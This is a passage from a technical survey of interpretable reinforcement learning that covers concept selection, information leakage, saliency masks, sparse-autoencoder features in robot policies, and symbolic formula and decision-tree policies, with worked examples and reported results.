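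This condition is important because Q-distance measures differences in value as well as in the best choice. In the invented depression trial, two patients who differ only in employment are at distance 10, while two who differ only in insomnia are at distance 2. Without this condition, if DRS could keep only one variable, it would keep employment, which is only predictive. But employment separates only half of the pairs that need different treatments, while insomnia separates all of them. With ρ = 0.75, the value Raman and colleagues use, DRS has to select insomnia.

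The paper proves that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error if ρ is zero and the algorithm separates pairs strictly in order of their Q-distance. Its experiments use ρ = 0.75 and drop the ordering rule, which performed worse in practice, so the proof doesn't cover the version tested.

### When the concept detectors make mistakes

With imperfect detectors, two states that differ in a concept may still look the same. If a detector is right with probability δ and its errors are independent, its outputs for the two states differ with probability

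p = δ² + (1 − δ)².

For δ = 0.95 this is 0.905, and for δ = 0.85 it is 0.745. A second algorithm, DRS-log, replaces the yes-or-no value of Y with the probability that at least one selected concept separates the pair. If two concepts with 85% accuracy both distinguish the same two states, at least one separates them with probability 1 − 0.255² = 0.935. DRS-log may therefore keep a second concept as a backup, whereas DRS gains nothing from separating a pair twice. DRS-log is named for the logarithm, which turns the product of the failure probabilities into a sum that is easier to optimise.

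The formula for p also counts cases where both outputs are wrong. The two states then look different, but each looks like the other, which doesn't help a policy. At 95% accuracy, this happens only 0.25% of the time. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a more serious problem because a detector may fail consistently in one kind of situation. Raman and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a low abstraction error if detectors make mistakes in the worst possible places.

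They tested both algorithms on the cart-pole, a grid world with a locked door, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes. In each task they kept a quarter of the available concepts, for example 3 of 12 for the cart-pole and 57 of 228 for Pong. They compared DRS with random selection, selection of the concepts whose values vary most, and a greedy search for concepts that explain the variation in Q-values.

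With perfect detectors, DRS outperformed the best of these baselines by 159% on the cart-pole, 44% on insulin dosing, 28% in the grid world and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. With neural detectors, DRS and DRS-log were at least 58% better than the alternatives on the cart-pole and had the best or nearly the best results in the grid world, Pong and Boxing. The agent in the grid world can hardly find the door without knowing which way it is facing. DRS kept an average of three of the four concepts for this direction, while the greedy and variance methods kept none.

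Detector accuracy mattered about as much as the choice of concepts. On the cart-pole, with rewards scaled from 0 to 100, a policy using three concepts detected with 95% accuracy earned a reward of 77. Policies earned at most 43 when detection accuracy was 85%, and at most 38 when they used only two concepts.

People can also correct a concept while the agent is running. If the detector has mistaken an open door for a closed one, a person can change the value and f will recompute the action. Ye and colleagues simulated this by adding errors to the concept values and then restoring the true values one concept at a time. The reward rose as they restored more. Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of the selected concepts, in tests that mostly used deliberately undertrained detectors and policies. After the corrections, DRS outperformed the alternatives by 40% on the cart-pole, 87% in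 the grid world, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

These percentages compare selection methods with each other, and the improvement from the corrections themselves could be much smaller. On the cart-pole, the reward with DRS rose by 7% when half of the concepts were corrected and by 30% when three quarters were. The corrections were also always right, whereas real users would sometimes be wrong.

DRS still requires human judgement. It uses an already trained policy to determine which concepts matter, so it can pass on that policy's mistakes. The bank of concepts for Pong includes the position and speed of the opponent's paddle, and nothing in the algorithm prevents it from selecting them. Fifty-seven concepts are also a lot to follow, especially when a neural network turns them into an action.

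### When a concept carries more than its name

In these experiments, Raman and colleagues preserved information by having the detectors pass their raw scores to the policy without rounding them to yes or no. Some of that information may have nothing to do with the named concept, which researchers call information leakage.

For example, suppose the detector for "the door is open" gives 0.91 when the agent has the key and 0.97 when it doesn't. Both scores mean "open" to a person, but the policy can use the difference to find out about the key. A score with two decimal places can distinguish about a hundred situations, and a rounded one only two. In Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, the formal definition compares the detector's output Ĉ with the true concept C. There is leakage about a target Y, such as the right action, if

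I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information.

Leakage can occur even when a model isn't deliberately trained to produce it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts for 3 and 4. For a 7 or an 8, both true concept values are "no", so they can't distinguish the odd digit from the even one. But the detectors' scores depend on the digit's shape, so they can still help identify it.

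One way to look for leakage is to replace the detector's outputs with the true concept values. If the policy has been relying on hidden information, its performance should fall. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the reward of teams of agents fell slightly in such a test. This suggests at most a little leakage, though a policy could also do worse because it had adapted to its detector's usual errors.

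Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of the hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes classifiers that predict from such rounded values. Ye and colleagues similarly give the policy only the most likely value of each discrete concept. Their agents still earned at least 99% of the maximum reward in all four tasks with discrete concepts, so good performance evidently does not always require leakage.

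Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage can make a model more accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, as most real lists are. For example, a classifier that has no concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles. Suitable training can ensure that a model with leakage still responds correctly when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if an important concept is missing.

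This defence is more convincing for accuracy than for interpretability. A policy that acts only on rounded concepts may act badly when a concept is missing from the list, but the listed values still determine its action or the probability of each action. If the door-and-key policy has no concept for the key, its failures at the door suggest that the list is incomplete, and someone can add the missing concept. With leakage, the policy may open the door reliably, but a reader who sees "door closed" in two situations can't tell why the agent acts differently in them.

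## Finding features inside a trained policy

A list of concepts has to be built into a policy when it is designed. Many policies that people want to understand are already-trained neural networks that turn images directly into actions, and rebuilding them around named concepts would mean retraining them. Researchers can instead leave the policy unchanged and look for the features it uses, either in the image or in the numbers the network computes from it.

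### Masks that preserve the action

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to find the parts of an image that are enough to reproduce the policy's action. This network outputs a mask m(s), with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the image s. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the pixels with low values, and the original policy π then receives the result. For each recorded image, the training loss is

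½ ‖π(m(s) · s) − π(s)‖² + α · (sum of the mask values).

The first term is small if the policy takes nearly the same action with the masked image as with the original. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps the mask small. Training needs no human labels because the data are 50,000 pairs of images and actions recorded from the policy.

The mask depends on α as well as on the policy. If α is 0.0001, adding 300 pixels that show a road marking to the mask increases the penalty by 0.03. Adding them therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more than 0.03, which is equivalent to removing an error of about 0.24 in a steering command that ranges from −1 to 1.

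In Duckietown, a driving simulator where the agent has to follow the right-hand lane, the masks highlighted the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the centre. On nine of ten maps, the policy earned more reward with masked images than with full ones, which suggests that the background had been interfering with its driving. But this improvement also means that the mask changes the policy's behaviour, so it partly corrects the policy it is supposed to explain.

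To score the masks, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the centre line by hand as the features that matter. Their feature overlapping rate is the share of the marked area that the mask keeps, and their background elimination rate is the share of everything else that it removes. If the lines cover 1,000 of an image's 19,200 pixels, and the mask keeps 800 of those pixels and 700 others, the rates are 0.8 and about 0.96. Across masks of different sizes for the same policy, the product of the two rates accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in return on four maps.

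These rates measure agreement with what people expect a driver to look at. If a policy used a lake beside the road to decide how to steer, an accurate mask would highlight the lake and get a low score.

### Masks that preserve the reward

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that matching actions explains the neural network but not the agent, whose aim is to collect reward. Suppose a driving agent moves left by 0.15 to avoid an oncoming car, when 0.12 would have worked equally well. A mask that has to reproduce the exact action may include details that don't affect the outcome.

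They also compare an agent that moves right to catch one ball with an agent that moves right to dodge another. The actions are the same, so they expect action matching to give both agents the same mask. This example is less convincing because the agents have different policies, and hiding one of the balls could easily change the action of only one agent.

Their alternative looks for a mask that preserves the reward. The environment does not provide a formula for how the reward changes with the action, so ordinary gradient training cannot adjust the mask. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the choice of mask as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, with the reward

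−D( R(s, π(s)), R(s, π(m(s) · s)) ),

where D is the distance between the two rewards. The same penalty on the size of the mask applies.

The two teams compared methods by measuring the return of policies that received only the pixels each method kept. The comparison included two older kinds of map. Gradient maps show how strongly the policy's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and perturbation maps show how much blurring part of the image changes that output.

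| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The learned masks clearly keep more of what the games require, but matching rewards and matching actions give similar results. The scores show that the kept pixels are enough to play well, but not that the original policy relied on them.

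Matching a single reward works poorly when rewards arrive late. In the sailing problem, the reward is the progress the boat has already made, so every sail setting matches it and the best mask would be empty. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that matches the sum of several rewards. When this version summed rewards over ten steps in the driving task, the mask highlighted the lines further ahead.

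### Testing what a map suggests

Importance maps like those for the Pong agents are also called saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use them and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. For example, if a map highlights the ball in Pong, the agent may be following the ball, or it may only be checking whether the ball is in play.

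Atrey and colleagues propose treating such claims as hypotheses and testing them with counterfactuals, by comparing how the agent behaves in the original game and in a changed version. They applied this to three types of saliency map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are best used to explore an agent's behaviour and not to explain it. Delfosse and colleagues ran such a test by making the opponent's paddle in Pong invisible.

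The learned masks are saliency maps too, so they need the same tests. In Duckietown, action matching highlighted the left and right white lines and the yellow centre line. Reward matching highlighted only the right white line, except when the left one was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines from the road one at a time. Without the yellow line, the policy drove about as well as before. Without the left line it did slightly worse, and without the right line its return fell sharply.

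This is better evidence than either mask. It also casts doubt on the earlier study's overlap scores, because that study counted the yellow line as one of the two features that matter.

However, the yellow line did affect the policy's exact actions. The actions chosen from masked and unmasked images differed more when the line was missing, and less when the road had two extra yellow lines. Yang and colleagues regard this as a kind of overfitting, but concede that action matching helps people predict what the agent will do. The yellow line is therefore useful for predicting the next steering command, even though the right white line is the only one the agent can't drive without.

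They also retrained the policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as further proof that the line is irrelevant, but a network trained without yellow lines may still react to one when it appears.

### Rewriting a layer as a list of features

A mask shows which pixels are relevant but not which quantity the policy computes from them. The pixels around a ball can reveal its position, its size and, over several frames, its speed. The network may represent any of these in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single activation rarely corresponds to one quantity, because a network can spread each quantity over several activations and so represent more quantities than a layer has activations.

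A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It has a long list of directions u₁, …, u_m, each as long as the activation vector x, and it rewrites x as a weighted sum of them:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m.

Here b is a constant vector, and each α is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use, the loss is

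‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m).

The first term is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, and the second is an L1 penalty that makes most of the features inactive.

For example, suppose that a layer has three activations, x = (1.3, 1.0, 0.9), that b is zero, and that there are six features. The first three directions are the coordinates themselves, the fourth is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the fifth is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the sixth is (0, 0.6, −0.8). Then

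x = 1.5 · (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) + 0.5 · (0.6, 0, 0.8),

so the list of feature activations is (0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The list (1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) would rebuild x equally well, but with λ = 0.1 its loss is 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the first list. With λ = 1, it would even be cheaper to drop the fifth feature and accept the error, since the loss would fall from 2 to 1.75. The choice of λ therefore affects which features a reader gets to see.

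If one feature is active whenever a robot's gripper is near a bowl, and another whenever the gripper is about to close, a person can describe an activation that combines them in words. The loss doesn't require features to have such meanings, so researchers have to look for the meanings after training.

### An agent that guesses hidden rules

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they knew which features to expect. The agent must clear a board of nine objects by moving each into the correct one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket. Under the first, circles belong in bucket 0 and squares in bucket 2. Under the second, circles belong in bucket 1 and squares in bucket 0. The agent is told only whether a bucket accepted its object, so a good strategy is to try one rule and switch if the first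 move fails, which the trained agent often does.

Tan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the agent's 256 activations at each decision, with an extra loss term that favours features from which a linear model can predict the agent's action. They matched a concept, such as "the agent picks a star", with every feature that had a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that the concept was true in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active.

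On 10,000 held-out activations, these features covered 79% of the decisions in which a shape concept was true and all of those in which a bucket concept was true. They also produced many false positives. When any feature for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features in a group had false positives on different decisions, which raised the group's total.

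Some individual features are easier to interpret. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square into bucket 2. This feature is number 8,720 on the list, so the list is at least 34 times as long as the set of activations it describes.

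The loss favoured features that predict the action, which includes the choice of bucket, so it isn't surprising that such features appeared. Tan and colleagues compared the features with recorded decisions but did not change any of the features, so they may reflect the agent's decisions without contributing to them.

### Features in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually learn from recorded demonstrations more than from rewards, but they are still policies. Researchers now often apply sparse autoencoders to two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5, mostly in simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

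Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks, about half of them successful, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features. For each feature, they looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed, and for feature 1578, 28 succeeded. A vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when a feature's activity rose. For feature 480 in one task, it described the arm moving towards the handle of a moka pot without holding the pot.

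They tested how well these descriptions predicted when a feature was active in held-out clips. The score, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The average over 12 feature-task pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. So the descriptions contain some information, though one scored only 0.42, far worse than its shuffled version.

The link between features and failure may be partly due to task difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that merely detected two moka pots would usually precede failure. This is less of a concern for feature 480, because the failures linked to it came from four tasks. Rogers and colleagues offer the descriptions only as possible causal explanations.

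Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, went on to change the features. Their program finds moments at which the path of the robot's hand changes, and groups similar moments into events such as grasping and releasing an object. It then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at these events. In new attempts, they set one highly ranked feature at a time to zero and left the rest of the activation alone. These are the average success rates for one layer in each part of the two models:

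| Part of the policy | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The autoencoder for OpenVLA had 32,768 features, of which about 8% were ever active in this layer. Features tied to events mattered most. The two parts of π0.5 had 2,048 and 1,024 features. In the first part, hardly any single feature mattered, but in the second, removing almost any highly ranked feature ruined the robot's performance. If the robot fails when a feature is removed, the policy needs that feature, but the failure doesn't show what the feature represents.

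Smaller changes are more informative. Multiplying one feature in the action part of π0.5 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot still succeeded in every trial. The first feature came from the random sample, though, so finding it did not require the ranking by events. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

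Ahmed and colleagues connected feature names with changes more directly. Before examining any activations, they fixed a list of concepts that included states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decisions, such as "the arm goes down next". They used four times as many features as the layer had activations. They kept a feature's name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, both in the original recordings and in new ones. For OpenVLA, the new recordings included a task not used in the analysis. None of OpenVLA's individual neurons met this standard.

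They then held one named feature at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions in activation space had little effect. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a feature has the effect its name suggests.

The same test on π0.5 gave the opposite result. Holding the feature for movement in the positive x direction at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while doing the same with random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. They maintain that the feature's name is still correct, although a reader who relied on it would have predicted the wrong movement.

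### Telling real features from chance ones

The number of meaningful features found also depends on the analysis. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general, because most were active only in particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed's group argues that the low proportion came from averaging all the activations for a camera frame before training the autoencoder.

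With thousands of features and dozens of concepts, some matches will occur by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, the artificial copies that SEEK uses to limit false selections. The method was tested on a small language model, using sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or not. It selected 129 of the 512 most active features, out of 32,768 in total, with a target of at most 10% false selections.

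Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. A feature for the past tense could be real but unrelated to whether a review is positive. The 10% target also relies on an accurate model of how the features vary. Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, but one selected feature was inactive for about 95% of the sentences, so its distribution is far from normal.

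For a policy, the action could replace the sentiment label. Knockoffs still would not show that the network uses the selected features, because showing that requires changing the features.

Better autoencoders might help, but it is hard to tell which ones are better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders on language models. Two of its scores, which measure the effects of deleting features, sometimes got worse as an autoencoder received more training. On artificial data with known features, one of these scores was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. The most reliable test, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a labelled concept, still did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders.

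SAEBench also includes a test similar to the one Rogers and colleagues used, in which a language model predicts from a feature's description when that feature will be active. The test gave almost the same score each time it was repeated, but Chanin could not check the test against known features because the artificial data contain no text. The audit did not cover robot policies, whose true features are also unknown.

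### The policy is still complex

Even a complete list of correctly named features would not be a simpler policy. Jin and colleagues show this by replacing OpenVLA's activations with ones the autoencoder rebuilt from its features. In layer 16, the rebuilt activations kept 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. As with principal components, the task can depend on a tiny share of the variance.

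π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time with rebuilt activations, so its features do contain almost everything it needs. But about 64 of them are active at once for each part of the input, and the later layers still have to turn them into a movement.

The features can still help someone supervise such a policy. Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to detect failing attempts by π0.5 with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. Explaining the failures was harder. A language model given the record of named features for OpenVLA identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A person also still has to run the whole network to find out what the robot will do in a new situation.

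## Policies written as formulas and trees over few inputs

Maes and colleagues wanted to find policies that a person can work through by hand. They listed every formula up to a certain length and tested which one made the best policy.

### Searching every short formula

Each formula gives a score to every possible action in the current state, and the policy takes the action with the highest score, breaking ties at random. A policy can use a Q-function in the same way, but these scores only have to rank a good action first, not predict the return.

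A formula can contain:

- the state variables and the variables that describe the action,
- the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7,
- addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum,
- square root, logarithm, absolute value, change of sign and reciprocal.

In a second version of the search, formulas can also use the reward and the next state, which a simulator predicts for each action. A prime marks these predicted values, so v′ is the next speed.

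The length of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it. Several formulas can describe the same policy. For example, if u is the only action variable, then u, u + 3 and 5u all make the agent choose the largest u. Maes and colleagues therefore define the complexity of a policy as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, which is 1 in this case. This measure depends on the grammar, which here has no sine operation. A policy that needs the sine of an angle could be short in a grammar that has one.

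The search has three steps:

1. The program lists all formulas with at most K symbols, where K is 5 or 6.
2. It computes which action each formula selects in a sample of states, usually 100. If several formulas select the same action in every sampled state, it keeps only the shortest.
3. It treats the remaining formulas as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, where a player has to find the best machine by trying them. Trying a formula means simulating one episode with it.

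For Linear Point, the simplest of the six test problems, the second step reduces 106,856 formulas with up to five symbols to 907 policies. The reduction is approximate because two policies could agree on the sample and differ elsewhere.

In the third step, the program first tries each formula once. It then repeatedly picks the formula with the highest value of

average return + 2 / (number of episodes so far).

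A formula with an average return of 5 after ten episodes has a value of 5.2, while one with a return of 4 after a single episode has a value of 6, so the program tries the second one next. It soon stops trying poor formulas and uses most of the episodes to test promising ones. With six symbols, the program simulated ten million episodes per problem. The longest search, for a policy that balances a bicycle, took about 17 days.

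### What six symbols can express

Maes and colleagues compared the best formulas with two methods that don't give a readable rule. One is fitted Q iteration. The other is a planner that uses the simulator to try every sequence of ten actions before each decision. These are the scores for formulas with up to six symbols:

| Task | Formula without simulator | Formula with simulator | Ten-step planner | Fitted Q iteration |
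|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Point | 5.642 | 5.642 | 5.622 | – |
| Left or Right | 64.28 | 64.32 | 60.45 | 64.3 |
| Car on the hill | 0.174 | 0.282 | −0.116 | 0.29 |
| Acrobot | 0.0002 | 0.0157 | 0.0001 | 0.0447 |
| Bicycle | −0.0004 | 0 | – | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 5.2 million | 3,744 million | 3,023 million | 4,160 million |

The comparison with fitted Q iteration slightly favours the formulas, because fitted Q iteration learned from a limited set of transitions while the formula search could simulate as many as it needed. Maes and colleagues write that six symbols are enough to beat the planner on every task, but six were not enough for HIV treatment without the simulator. On the Acrobot, the formulas did much worse than fitted Q iteration, perhaps partly because they lacked sines and cosines.

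In Linear Point, a point moves along a line with position y and speed v. The agent pushes it left (a = −1) or right (a = 1) to keep it near the middle, where y = 0. The best formula without the simulator is

−a(y + v).

Since a can only be −1 or 1, the score is highest when a and y + v have opposite signs. The policy is therefore

a = −sign(y + v).

The sum y + v is where the point would be after one unit of time if its velocity stayed the same. The agent pushes the point back towards the middle unless the point is already returning fast enough. At y = 0.5 and v = −0.2, the sum is 0.3, so the agent pushes left. At y = 0.5 and v = −0.8, the sum is −0.3, so the agent pushes right to slow the point down.

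With only five symbols, the best formula was |v − a|, which scored 4.827. It always pushes against the current motion and ignores the position. A sixth symbol allowed the formula to include the position as well. A limit on length therefore also selects variables, based on how much they improve the policy's return, whereas many of the earlier methods selected variables that predict rewards or values.

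The formula for the car on the hill has a fault that a reader can find without running the policy. Without the simulator, the best formula is u(√7 − v), where u is the engine's force and v is the speed. The car accelerates whenever its speed is below √7, or about 2.65, and brakes above that, which helps it stay below the speed limit of 3. It never reverses to gain momentum, so it will never reach the summit if it starts at rest at the bottom of the valley.

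With the simulator, the best formula was r − 1/max(p′, v′), where p′ is the next position and v′ the next speed. It also has six symbols and performed nearly as well as fitted Q iteration, but is much harder to understand. For a car at rest at the bottom, accelerating gives a next speed of about 0.4 and a score of −1/0.4 = −2.5. Reversing gives a next speed of about −0.4, which is larger than the next position of about −0.5, so the score is −1/(−0.4) = 2.5. The car reverses, as it should, but only because the reciprocal changes sign at zero. Few readers would notice this, so a formula's length is only a rough guide to its readability.

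### Two of six variables for treating HIV

In the HIV problem, the state has six variables and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs, so it has four actions. The best formula is

√E′ / ln(T₁′).

E is the concentration of immune cells that respond specifically to the infection, and T₁ is the concentration of healthy CD4 cells, the main target of the virus. The policy simulates all four drug combinations and chooses the one with the highest score. Maes and colleagues interpret this as strengthening the immune response without letting T₁ rise too far, because more CD4 cells help the virus replicate.

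The formula also shows how much each variable affects the score. In the test's starting state, where T₁ is 163,573, a 10% increase in E′ raises the score by about 5%, but a 10% increase in T₁′ lowers it by less than 1%. A doctor may still object that the policy lowers a treatment's score for a higher count of healthy CD4 cells, which HIV treatment normally aims to achieve. This behavior would be hard to discover in a neural network.

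In a test with a single starting state, this policy's score was 90% of fitted Q iteration's. But the formula is only the last step of the decision, after the simulator predicts E′ and T₁′ from the current state and the drugs. A reader who wants to know why one treatment gives a higher E′ therefore has to understand the simulator too.

Without the simulator, the best score was about 700 times lower. The best five-symbol formula was (T₁\* − T₂)ε₁, where T₁\* and T₂ are two other state variables and ε₁ is the dose of the first drug. The formula doesn't include the second drug, so the policy chooses that drug's dose at random. Maes and colleagues suggest that five symbols are too few to include the state and both drugs. Allowing six symbols did not help, because the best formula still left out the second drug.

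### Evolving longer formulas

Listing every formula soon becomes impractical. For the HIV problem with the simulator, raising the limit from five symbols to six increased the number of formulas from about 990,000 to 18.5 million. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, point out this problem and evolve formulas instead. They designed their method for industrial systems such as gas turbines, where trying out bad policies is too costly, so it needs only recorded transitions. It first trains neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, then evolves formulas that output the action directly, scoring each by its return in this learned model.

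The program keeps the best formula at each level of complexity, so an expert can decide how much performance to give up for a simpler rule. Each variable, constant, addition or multiplication adds 1 to a formula's complexity, each division adds 2 and each "if" adds 5. Experts can change these numbers to reflect what they find easy to read.

In the mountain car task, the simplest policy has a complexity of 1:

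action = velocity.

Under the simplest rule, the engine pushes in the direction the car is already moving, so each swing takes it higher until it reaches the top. However, a car standing still at the lowest point would get no push. Hein and colleagues report that this rule succeeds but give no separate score for it. Rules with a complexity of at least 5 reached the top sooner, with a median penalty of 41.8 in the learned model, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy whose complexity on the same scale is 1,581.

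Hein and colleagues also ran the evolution ten times for each task. On the cart-pole, the choice of variables and the ratios between their weights were consistent across runs. Girgin and Preux did not report whether their evolved features were consistent across runs.

Hein and colleagues' third task, the industrial benchmark, imitates the difficulties of controlling real plants. The agent receives six measurements from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers, and adjusts three controls called velocity, gain and shift. The evolved formulas use only a few of these numbers, and different runs again found similar rules. In the published formulas, the change in shift always depends on the value of shift two to four steps earlier and on the setpoint, which represents outside demand.

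Evolving formulas to copy the neural policy's actions worked almost as well on the mountain car, clearly worse on the cart-pole, and failed on the industrial benchmark. A short formula can't match a network everywhere. If the program measures only the average difference between their actions, it can't distinguish the differences that harm performance from those that don't.

*Interpretable policy derivation for reinforcement learning based on evolutionary feature synthesis* (2020) uses a variant of genetic programming to extract a policy from a neural network, and adapts the set of allowed operations to each problem. In four tasks, it performed better than ordinary genetic programming, and its formulas were about as interpretable.

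### A formula that depends on its simulator

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a neural network to generate the formulas one symbol at a time. Training rewards the network for its best formulas instead of its average ones. When a task has several action variables, the method starts with an ordinary neural policy and replaces its outputs with formulas one by one. Across eight tasks, the formula policies had a better average rank than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

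Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examine one of these policies, which swings a pendulum up and balances it:

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

Here a is the torque, θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular speed. The simulator limits the torque to between −2 and 2.

Near the upright position, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, so the formula gives a torque of approximately −20.5θ − 3.1ω + 0.27. This torque pushes against both the tilt and the motion, as an engineer's controller would. When the pendulum hangs straight down, sin θ is 0 and cos θ is −1, so the torque is 3.12ω + 0.27, which pushes with the motion and makes the swing larger, like the mountain car rule. The behaviour switches when the pendulum passes the horizontal, because cos θ changes sign there.

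This policy had an average return of −150, and a deep neural network had −149. Cyranka and colleagues then replaced the simulator's method for calculating motion in small steps with another standard approximation of the same physics. The formula's return fell to −703, while the network's was −138. Cyranka and colleagues also proved, with computer-assisted calculations, that under the new method the pendulum can repeat the same motion forever without settling upright. I did not find this problem in my reading above because each part of the formula looks sensible.

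Cyranka and colleagues saw a similar drop with formulas they derived themselves, which contained no division. One fell from −165 to −659, while a network with only ten neurons fell from −157 to −304. They conclude that policies with more parameters are more robust. Hein and colleagues found the opposite on the cart-pole and the industrial benchmark, where formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the neural policy when run outside the learned model. They think the network had learned to exploit the model's errors. Each result comes from only a few tasks, so neither supports a general rule, and a readable formula needs testing outside its own simulator as much as a network does.

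Short formulas make some proofs easier. In a second task, where a cart has to swing up a pole, Cyranka and colleagues could prove how badly a formula performs in its worst episodes. They could not do this for the deep network, because the bounds on rounding errors grew too wide as the calculation passed through its layers.

### Copying a network into a tree or a program

Distillation, which trains a simple policy to imitate a complex one, also works with decision trees. The basic procedure is to run the network, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to these pairs. A tree with three levels of questions can use at most seven variables, and a person following one decision answers only three questions.

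The main difficulty is that the tree's mistakes can lead to states the network never visited, so the records contain no examples of them. A common remedy is to run the tree, record the network's actions for the states the tree reaches, and refit the tree with these examples added.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) write policies as short programs in a language designed for the task. They search for programs that behave like a trained network. People can read the programs, and software can check whether they meet given requirements.

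Other methods avoid the copying step. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo train a model made of logical rules directly on rewards. One such rule might be "open the door if the agent has the key and the door is ahead, or if the door is already unlocked". People can edit the rules after training.

### Shapley values and simple copies

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines distillation with Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among its inputs. Suppose the probability of braking is 0.2 if nothing about the state is known, 0.5 if only the speed is known, 0.3 if only the distance is known, and 0.9 if both are known. Learning the speed first adds 0.3, and learning it second adds 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.25 for distance. The two values add up to the whole increase from 0.2 to 0.9.

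When an input is unknown, ReShap averages the policy's output over the states that match the known inputs, so correlated inputs share the credit. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle almost determines the height of the ball. ReShap would therefore give both heights nearly equal Shapley values even if the policy used only the paddle's, and readers could not tell from the values which one it used.

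ReShap uses Shapley values only to describe the policy. To build a readable copy of the policy, it records the trained network over 1,000 episodes and fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded states and actions. In the two Atari games, these models take as input 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, they take the eight original state variables.

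The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's. PPO, DQN and A2C are three algorithms for training the network.

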